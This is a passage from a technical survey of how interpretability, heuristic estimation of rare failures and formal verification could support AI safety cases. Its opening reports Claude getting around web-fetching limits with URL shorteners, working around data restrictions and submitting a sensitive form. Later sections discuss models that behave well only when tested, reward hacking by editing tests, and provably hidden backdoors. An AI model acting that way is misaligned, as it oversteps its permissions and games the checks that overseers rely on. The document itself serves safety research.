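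Unlike the benchmarks they examined, many of the audits in system cards already give the model tools and let it act over many steps. But the general argument applies to those audits too, as Anthropic's experience shows. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. An audit that gave Claude no web-fetching tool could not have revealed the first of these. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

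Developers can test the model in many set-ups and keep monitoring it after release. Anthropic already monitors internal use, and it based some of its scenarios for Opus 5.5 on real incidents. OpenAI replays real conversations for a similar purpose. Such tests can't cover every tool and workplace, but a safety case needs to cover only the uses it names. If a company later gives the model new tools, it has to show that the safety case still applies.

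Every deployment of a model has the same weights, so a direction in the model's activations that represents "this is forbidden" in the audit can also serve as a probe in deployment. However, software and context can change how often that direction becomes active and what the model does next. A low reading in the audit is therefore weak evidence about a system with different tools.

### Whether internals add anything

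Simpler methods might work as well as examining activations. The tests on planted flaws give this some support, since text-only tools did best in AuditBench. The system cards do too, since Anthropic raised its risk rating because of incidents, not because of anything it found in the activations.

However, if a model suspects it is being tested but never writes this down, someone reading the transcripts can't detect the suspicion or remove it to see what changes. Interpretability methods can attempt both directly, while simpler methods have to work indirectly, for example by making the scenarios more realistic and watching whether behaviour changes.

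Anthropic could test how much the readings of the model's internals add by giving one judge only the transcripts and another both the transcripts and the readings, then asking each to predict which scenarios would go worse under suppression. If the second judge did no better, the readings would add little to the transcripts, and the 43% would be hard to use in a safety case. If the second judge did much better, Anthropic could use the readings to find the scenarios where good results deserve the least trust.

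## Bounds and failure estimates computed from the weights

A safety case must include the model's failure rate, which developers currently measure by running the model many times. Someone who understood the model well enough could calculate the rate from the weights, and the result would also cover inputs nobody has tried. The two main attempts to do this are compact proofs, which turn an explanation of a model into a guaranteed minimum for its performance, and the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which aims for good estimates of very rare failures without a guarantee.

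### Proving that a model finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP and only 8,320 weights. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but every additional number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64. A list of 20 numbers would have about 10³⁶ possibilities.

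A shorter proof has two parts. The first is an argument on paper that a certain calculation never overestimates a model's accuracy, whatever the model's weights are. The second is that calculation, run on the weights of one particular model. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

To find such calculations, they first worked out how the models do the task:

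- Attention favours large numbers. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in value, almost regardless of which number comes last. Since *e*^1.24 is about 3.4, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.
- The head copies what it attends to. Attending to a number raises that number's own logit the most, except for roughly the seven smallest numbers.
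- The order of the numbers has almost no effect, and neither does the direct path by which the last number reaches the output without passing through the head.

For the input 12, 31, 50, 7, nearly all the attention goes to 50. An input such as 49, 49, 50, 49 is harder, because 50 gets only about 53% of the attention and the three 49s share the rest.

### From 16.8 million cases to 87,000

Suppose the largest number is *m*, the last number is *q*, and the other two are *a* and *b*. For the model to be right, *m* has to get a higher logit than every wrong answer. Take one wrong answer and ignore the small effect of order. The wrong answer's lead over *m* is then an average over the four positions, weighted by attention, plus a fixed contribution from the direct path. Multiplying by the total unnormalised attention, which is positive, turns this into a plain sum with one term for each position:

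*g*(*a*) + *g*(*b*) + *g*(*m*) + *g*(*q*)

The model prefers *m* if the sum is negative. But this sum is exactly the average of two others:

½[2*g*(*a*) + *g*(*m*) + *g*(*q*)] + ½[2*g*(*b*) + *g*(*m*) + *g*(*q*)]

These two sums belong to the inputs *a*, *a*, *m*, *q* and *b*, *b*, *m*, *q*. If the model is right on both inputs, both sums are negative, so their average is too, and the model must also be right on *a*, *b*, *m*, *q*. For example, checking 12, 12, 50, 7 and 31, 31, 50, 7 is enough to cover 12, 31, 50, 7.

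The proof therefore only needs to consider the largest number, the last number and one other, which gives about 87,000 combinations. It assumes the least favourable order for each and reuses calculations that many combinations share. This takes about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. The guarantee is lower than the true accuracy because the proof counts an input as wrong whenever one of the simpler inputs fails, even if the model gets the original input right.

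A still shorter proof uses the fact that larger numbers get more attention. If the third number is far below the largest, it gets so little attention that its exact value hardly affects the output. The proof can therefore group all such numbers together and assume the worst copying result any of them could produce. If the model is still right in that case, it is right for all of them. This leaves little more than the combinations of largest and last number to check.

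Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation because it gives the unexplained part of a model the worst value it could have. The adversary in parameter decomposition also searches for the most damaging values but may miss them, whereas a proof has to allow for all of them.

Assuming the worst for each part separately can make the bound much too low. In an invented example, one quantity is 0 in case A and 10 in case B, and another is between 9 and 11 in case A and between −1 and 1 in case B. Their sum is always at least 9, but adding their separate minimums, 0 and −1, guarantees only −1 because those minimums come from different cases. Moving the second quantity's average in each case (10 in A and 0 in B) into the first quantity gives a better bound. The first quantity then equals 10 in both cases, and what remains of the second is at least −1, so the sum is guaranteed to be at least 9.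 This method doubled the bound of the shorter proof.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check the largest, the last and one other number | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

For safety, the failure rate matters more than the accuracy. The second proof guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 4.7%, almost 60 times the real rate of 0.08%, even though its bound on accuracy looks close to the true value.

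### Better explanations and growing errors

The researchers tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the shortest kind. They measured how much each strategy leaves unexplained by counting the free values needed to describe the model's behaviour once the strategy's assumptions hold. The count is about a billion for brute force, about 16,000 for the second proof in the table, and 4,000 to 8,000 for the shortest proofs. Shorter proofs thus tended to rely on more understanding, though all of these strategies build on one team's explanation of one kind of model.

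More faithful explanations also tended to give better bounds. Some proofs approximate the table of attention scores by a single pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. On average, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was generally higher for models in which the pattern was more dominant. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio between the two strengths accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

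The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and approximating the finished table by one pattern leaves only a small error. But multiplying out the matrices takes computation. Approximating each matrix separately to avoid that computation made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound was useless.

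Suppose each of 32 entries has an error of 0.1, either positive or negative. If the signs are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1 × √32, or 0.6. A proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 3.2, which is 5.7 times as much. If this happens in four multiplications in a row, the worst case is about 1,000 times the typical one. These models have only one layer, while a frontier model has dozens.

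*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test any explanation of a model's mechanism, however people found it. Wu and colleagues did this for group operations, the task for which the first section described two incomplete explanations. They turned their own explanation into a compact proof that gave useful accuracy bounds for many of their networks, which the earlier explanations had not done. Other researchers have worked on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The difficult part of that task is the MLP, which the models that find the largest number don't have.

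Each of these networks has a single layer of attention or hidden neurons and learned one mathematical task. There seems to be no compact proof for even a small language model. Gross and colleagues suggest that replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens may help, which ARC is trying to do.

### Estimates that further arguments can change

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out to make heuristic arguments as precise as proofs. A heuristic argument gives a best guess, usually by treating quantities as independent until someone points out a connection.

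Prime numbers provide an example. Near one billion, about 1 number in 21 is prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about 1 in 430 values of *n*. But if *n* is prime it is odd, so *n* + 2 is also odd and twice as likely to be prime as an average number, which raises the estimate to 1 in 215. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 1 in 290. Each argument improves the estimate without proving it, and a further argument could change it again, though it could not overturn a valid proof.

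For a neural network, the arguments would describe structure in the weights. According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), an estimator given no arguments should predict a high loss for a trained model, as if its weights were random. Good arguments about what the model has learned should then lower the prediction to the actual loss.

The same paper proposes using such estimates for rare catastrophes. If *M* is the model and *C* is a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise, the quantity of interest is

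E[*C*(*M*(*x*))],

the average over inputs *x*, which is the probability of a catastrophe. Sampling can't measure this if *C* almost never outputs 1.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how structure could help. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the weights show that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities takes only about 3 million.

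### Rare outputs in small transformers

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested methods for this problem on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They chose tokens that a model almost never predicts next in a given kind of text, such as English or hexadecimal code, and tried to estimate how often it predicts them.

One group of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that cause the rare output and then corrects for having favoured them. Suppose an output occurs only after one particular token, which makes up 1 in 50,000 tokens of normal text. A researcher could use that token in half of the samples and weight each occurrence of the output by (1/50,000) ÷ (1/2), or 1/25,000. If the output follows the token 10% of the time, it appears in 5% of the samples, and the estimate is 0.05 ÷ 25,000, or 2 in a million. This is the correct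 probability, and a few hundred samples are enough to get close to it.

The other methods, called activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to its activations or logits, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the rare output. They don't require finding an input that causes that output.

| Method | Error, first model | Error, second model |
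|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Activation extrapolation, better version | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Importance sampling guided by gradients | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Importance sampling by random search | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The errors are averages over eight kinds of text. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. According to the summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the team then moved to simpler networks with random weights, where it could develop the theory.

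A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), describes weaknesses of both groups. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no input that causes them and estimates their probability as zero. A zero estimate would be especially dangerous if the model had a hidden objective, because a trigger that is hard to find would appear not to exist. Importance sampling also needs the exact probability of every input text. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events because real activations contain more extreme values than the fitted distribution assumes.

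The follow-up breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If a score has to pass ten levels, and one in ten cases that reach each level pass it, the event has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Researchers can estimate each step from a moderate number of samples, provided that the score rises gradually towards the event. It might not do so for a backdoor that is triggered only by an exact password.

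### The matching sampling principle

ARC's present goal is more general. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any kind of network, a suitable explanation of the weights makes it possible to estimate the average output at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computing power. If the budget allows 1/ε² runs of the network, the condition is

average squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the output,

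which is the error that sampling would have. For example, 10,000 runs correspond to ε = 0.01.

The explanation can't be much longer than the weights. It also can't just contain the answer, because the estimator has to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. People don't need to be able to read it, which is a major difference from most interpretability research. ARC expects an algorithm will have to use it.

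The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the main rule is not to extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and the explanation so far gives an expected average output of 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs, and the network outputs 1 on all of them. Sampling would put the average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 tested outputs as 1 and keeps the expected value of 0 for the rest.

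The rule makes sense for a model that may behave well only when it recognises a test, though that answer would be absurd for most purposes. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why.

ARC hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling would do far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit. This would make matching sampling a useful aim even though sampling is already available. ARC also hopes to build the explanation during training, for no more than the training itself costs. Even if this doubled the total cost, ARC would consider the expense small if it avoided a catastrophe.

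### What ARC can estimate so far

In 2025, ARC reported methods that are competitive with sampling on several random mathematical problems, including estimating the chance that a random point satisfies a set of random linear conditions. It also reported partial progress on a network with one trained layer.

The most developed result is for MLPs with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running inputs through the network.

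Suppose the first layer's inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. A neuron that computes 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂ then has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Setting its negative values to zero gives a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. A second neuron that computes 2*x*₁ has twice the spread, so its mean after the same step is about 0.8. If the output is three times the first neuron minus the second, its mean is about 3 × 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.4.

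After the first layer, the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants describe how the distribution differs from a bell curve. In a wide network, each neuron adds up so many inputs that the distribution stays close to a bell curve, and a few orders of cumulants are enough. When the method tracks cumulants up to order *K* in a network of width *n*, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*^*K*.

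For networks with a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of the method needs about *n* times less computation than sampling to reach the same small error. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. At a width of 256 and with the same number of operations, the method's error was around 1,000 times lower than sampling's for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower for four. At eight layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked four orders of cumulants.

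The advantage was greatest for rare events. If an event has probability *p*, the typical error of *N* samples, as a multiple of *p*, is about

1/√(*Np*).

At *p* = 1/*N*, the sampling error is as large as the probability, so sampling does no better than guessing zero. At *p* = 1/(100*N*), the error is ten times the probability. Wu and colleagues used about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, which makes the second probability about 1 in 570,000. Their error there was under 30% of the probability, and they continued to outperform the other methods until the events were almost 100 times rarer than that.

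They also trained a small network on such estimates, without any samples. This could help with safety, because normal training can't teach a model to avoid an event that never occurs during training. Training on the estimates was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimation method works well only while the weights are still close to random.

### Deeper networks and a contest

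In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC says that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones. Contestants may use sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best methods to avoid it.

The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers, and the next phase used 32. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that one team's analytic method did worse than plain sampling in the 32-layer phase. The team then switched to sampling that chooses inputs so that their errors partly cancel, and scored 23 times better than with its analytic method. This is one team's account, not an official result, but it suggests that the advantage of analytic methods over sampling in shallow networks may not carry over to deep ones, such as frontier models.

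Deep networks with random weights are still the easier problem, because a trained network also has structure that someone has to explain.

### A network with 432 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. In the family ARC has studied longest, each network reads a list one number at a time and must output the position of the second-largest number.

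| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Incomplete |

In the smallest network, the difference between the two logits is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the inputs. The coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. The network is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, *a*₀ and *a*₁ differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only when the inputs are almost equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

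ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by counting the bits of coincidence it leaves. Checking a weight's sign counts as one bit, and finding that two numbers agree to 1 part in 2,048 counts as 11. The explanation of the smallest network adds up to about 40 bits, which is plausibly how much training had to get right. An explanation that checked every region of a deep network this way would need far more bits than the weights contain.

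In the 432-weight network, ARC found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one position left out. For the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out each position in turn gives maximums of 9, 7 and 9. The maximum drops only when the largest number is left out, and it then equals the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

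But the trained network has only 16 neurons, too few to do it the same way, and ARC understands only about five of them well. ARC couldn't turn this partial explanation into an accuracy estimate as good as one from sampling, and says that doing so would be a major breakthrough. Readers have since described more neurons, mostly by observing their activations rather than deducing what they do from the weights.

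Even GPT-2 small has 124 million weights. Estimating one rare behaviour doesn't require understanding the whole model, and ARC considers matching sampling easier than full understanding. Still, these results make it unlikely that the approach will soon produce a number for a frontier model's safety case.

### Detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reason

Explanations could also help detect individual failures. Suppose a coding model's programs usually pass their tests because the programs are correct, but one passes because the model changed the tests. The usual explanation of why the tests pass doesn't apply to that program, even though the result looks the same. Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag such a case without anyone having to know about this kind of cheating in advance, whereas a lie probe needs examples of lies to learn from.

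Defining exactly what counts as a different reason is hard. If the explanation covers everything the model can do, it also covers changing the tests, so the detector will flag nothing. If the explanation is too narrow, the detector will flag every new but honest way of solving a problem.

An ARC researcher, speaking only for himself in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked, but he can't explain how it would work. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while studying why models perform well.

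He also gives a reason to follow the whole of training rather than only examine the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If part of a model were scrambled this way, analysing the finished weights could not explain it, but someone who had watched the structure form during training might still be able to.

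### What a bound on misalignment would need

Both approaches calculate an average score over a set of inputs, so someone has to specify the score and the inputs mathematically. This is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, because the inputs are equally likely and one line of code can check the answer. No one has a list of inputs or a way to check the answer for the claim that a model is aligned.

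ARC's best results assume that the inputs are random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Requests to a chatbot follow no known formula, so developers would have to estimate their distribution from samples. The ARC researcher considers relying on samples acceptable here because training may have shaped a model to look good to its developers, but users' requests as a whole were not shaped that way. However, developers can learn little from today's requests about the rare situations that matter most, such as a model's first real chance to disable its oversight. Someone would have to describe those situations and decide how likely they are.

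The score is the harder part. ARC suggests that the catastrophe detector could be a group of language models that carefully investigate each output. A bound would then apply to the detector's verdicts, and ARC acknowledges that even a proof that the detector raises an alarm less than once in a billion tasks wouldn't rule out a model clever enough to fool it.

Developers could avoid some of this difficulty by choosing narrower claims. For example, "the program never grants access without a valid password" is much easier to state precisely than "the program contains no security hole." The narrower claim is precise enough to check, and a low failure rate for it could support part of a safety case.

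For alignment as a whole, the ARC researcher says the goal would have to be a mathematically precise function that scores how good a model's outputs, or states of the world, are, even if it is far too slow to use in practice. He doubts that any concise set of rules can capture morality, and prefers an AI that helps users according to their present preferences and leaves hard questions to their future judgement. The scoring function would have to distinguish making the world better from persuading the user that it is better. He calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda, and says it will be years before anyone can test such methods.

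## Formal verification and Guaranteed Safe AI

Researchers can already prove narrow claims about networks far larger than those with compact proofs, without having to understand how the networks work. A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a region of possible inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that the network's output meets the condition for every input in the region. For a network that recognises traffic signs, the region might contain every image that differs from one photo of a stop sign by at most 1% in each pixel, and the condition would be that "stop sign" gets the highest score. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or, if it runs out of time, neither.

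### Interval bounds on a tiny network

The simplest method replaces each number with an interval and works out the smallest and largest value each step could produce. Take a network with two neurons, where ReLU sets negative values to zero:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Let *x*₁ lie between 1 and 2, and *x*₂ between 0 and 1. Then *h*₁ lies in [1, 3] and *h*₂ in [0, 2], so *y* lies in [1 − 2, 3 − 0] = [−1, 3]. This proves that *y* is at most 3 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

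It doesn't prove that *y* is never negative, although that is also true. Neither neuron receives a negative sum in this region, so *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which lies between 0 and 2. The intervals are too wide because they don't account for both neurons depending on the same *x*₁.

Interval arithmetic also gives loose bounds for *x* − *x*, which is always 0. If *x* is between 0 and 1, it gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], because it treats the two copies of *x* as if they could have different values. Cutting the range in half and treating each half separately narrows the result to [−½, ½], and *n* equal pieces give [−1/*n*, 1/*n*]. This is practical for one input, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image would create 2³⁰⁷² regions. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such loose bounds can lead to silly mistakes,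 but that this family of methods works well in practice.

Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the inputs. In the example, they would carry the formula 2*x*₂ forward and get the exact answer. This is harder when the input *u* to a ReLU could be positive or negative. If *u* is between −1 and 1, the verifier can enclose ReLU(*u*) between two straight lines, 0 below and (*u* + 1)/2 above. If the final bound is too loose, the verifier uses a method called branch and bound, splitting the problem into the cases *u* ≤ 0, where the output is 0, and *u* ≥ 0, where the output is *u*, and trying again on each.

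### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Eleven took part in 2026, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on some of these problems.

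| Task | Weights in the network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety of control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifying images, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifying images, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG-16 has slightly more weights than GPT-2 small, but the properties to be verified concern small changes to one image, in some cases to a single pixel. The transformers have under 80,000 weights and only two or three layers, yet the winner left over a third of their problems unsolved, partly because the benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases. Attention also multiplies quantities that depend on the same input, which tends to make bounds loose, just as bounding the two terms of *x* − *x* separately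 gives a range of values even though the result is always 0.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. The organisers gave it full marks because nobody had a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose wrong proofs. The organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers to other problems, and 94 from the tool in fourth place. Verifiers can have bugs, and many assume exact arithmetic, while the computers that run the networks round their results. The organisers would eventually like every claimed proof to come in a form that a separate program can check.

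The sentence task is the closest to what a chatbot does. In one part, a network must recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A larger model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the region is the smallest box that contains the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. A point in this box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the larger model.

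Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network classified 83.5% of small colour photos correctly. A verifier proved that its answer stays correct for 66.0% of the photos if each colour value changes by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

### What complexity theory rules out

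Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with *n* neurons has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Within one pattern, the network is linear and easy to check. The aircraft networks have 300 neurons, so they have up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can quickly find one or rule one out for every network. Such a method would also quickly solve many other problems that most computer scientists believe are hard.

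The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false. For the condition "*a* or *b* or not *c*", use the neuron ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*). It outputs 1 if *c* is true and the other two are false, which breaks the condition, and 0 otherwise. Adding up one such neuron for every condition gives zero only if all of them hold. To exclude fractions, add

ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − ½)

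for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A verifier that decides whether both sums can be zero at once has solved the puzzle.

The competition included 100 puzzles of this kind with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all. The theorem concerns the worst case, so this result doesn't contradict it. The winner also settled all 186 aircraft problems within the time limit of about two minutes each.

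Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program has a given property of its behavior, if some programs have that property and others lack it. This does not rule out verifying an AI system, because a fixed network with a limited input is not an arbitrary program. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. Any precisely stated property of the network's outputs is therefore decidable in principle by running it on every prompt, though the computation is far too large to carry out.

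The theorem becomes relevant if the model is part of an agent that can write and run any program with unlimited memory. Even then, it rules out only a method that works for every program. People can still prove that a particular program is correct, especially if they wrote it with a proof in mind.

### Backdoors that full access doesn't reveal

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) studied backdoors, which let someone who knows a secret change a model's output by slightly altering the input. Their most general construction, which works for any model, adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input that passes. This hides the backdoor from people who can only query the model, though someone who reads its code could notice the signature check.

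They also built the backdoors mentioned in the section on audits, which stay hidden even from people who have all the weights and the training data. The models have one hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly, except that the random weights come from a distribution with a secret direction built into it. Distinguishing this distribution from an ordinary one would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, for which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm exists. A version for ReLU neurons relies on a different problem that researchers also believe is hard.

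If a fast verifier never certifies any of these backdoored models as robust, it must also fail to certify almost all clean models, because no fast test can tell the two apart. A verifier that tried every possibility could distinguish them, but it would take far too long.

The result doesn't cover transformers, in which training adjusts every layer. It also requires an attacker who controls the training, so it isn't evidence that a model would develop an undetectable hidden objective on its own.

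### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A proof that a classifier gives stable answers doesn't establish what happens to people when someone uses it. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of approaches that would address this with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
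- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Together, the world model, safety specification and verifier give a quantitative guarantee, such as a less than 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a certain accident. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that because critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, AI systems at least as dangerous should meet standards at least as strict. They want developers to bear the burden of showing that a system is safe if it exceeds certain levels of risk or capability.

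As an invented example, suppose a neural network controls the pump of a water tank 10 metres deep.

- World model: if the level is *L* now, it will be *L* + *u* − *d* in an hour. The pump adds *u* metres and users take *d*, which is between 0 and 1.
- Specification: the level always stays between 1 and 10 metres.
- Controller: a network with a single neuron, *u* = ReLU(4 − *L*/2).

It is enough to find a range of levels that lies within the specification and that the system never leaves. The range from 2 to 9 metres works. If *L* is between 2 and 8, the next level is 4 + *L*/2 − *d*, which is between 4 and 8. If *L* is between 8 and 9, the pump is off and the next level is between 7 and 9. Both results are within the range, so checking a single hour proves that a tank that starts in the range will always stay there.

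Plain intervals would have failed because they combine a full tank with the pump rate for an almost empty one. With *L* in [2, 9] and *u* in [0, 3], they give a next level between 1 and 12.

To make the guarantee quantitative, suppose the chance that demand exceeds 1 metre in any given hour is at most one in ten million. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance that this happens at least once in a year is at most 8,760 ÷ 10,000,000, or just under 0.09%. The chance that the tank violates the specification within a year is no higher than that.

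The control problems in the competition have the same structure and use two to six variables to describe the system. The verifier must show that every state in a proposed safe set meets the safety constraint, and that the system never leaves the set. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems and found that half of the proposed certificates were wrong.

### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed course

David Dalrymple also launched a programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

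In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the team to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

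ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and shifted its applications to cybersecurity, though the existing projects will finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says rapid progress had disproved its assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

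The programme therefore relies less on persuading developers to restrict their most powerful models and more on using AI to make the rest of society harder to attack. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight new projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA expects to fund a few more projects through an open call.

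### Code that comes with a proof

In a proof assistant, a small program called the trusted kernel checks every step of a proof. The kernel rejects any proof with a wrong step, so an untrusted AI can write the proofs. Dalrymple expects this to make reward hacking much harder than ordinary testing does, since the code has to be correct in every case, not only in the tests.

The best-known precedent is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009, Klein and colleagues published a proof of its correctness that covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. Ammann notes that seL4 and other verified components later withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort needed to write proofs has historically grown steeply with system size, and the programme is betting that AI can change this.

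The case for formal verification is strongest in security. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), the computer scientist Dawn Song argued that finding and patching flaws can't keep up with automated attacks, because attackers need only one flaw while defenders have to fix them all. At the same event, Max Tegmark presented "vericoding", in which a language model writes code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. In a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues, general-purpose language models succeeded on 82% of specifications in the language Dafny but only 27% in Lean. The two sets contained different problems, so the rates aren't directly comparable, and newer models may do considerably better.

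Two researchers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the verification competition, in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 of the main track's problems, and the organisers rejected none of its answers. That is an excellent test record, but the code has not been proved correct, so a bug could still make Vibecheck certify an unsafe network.

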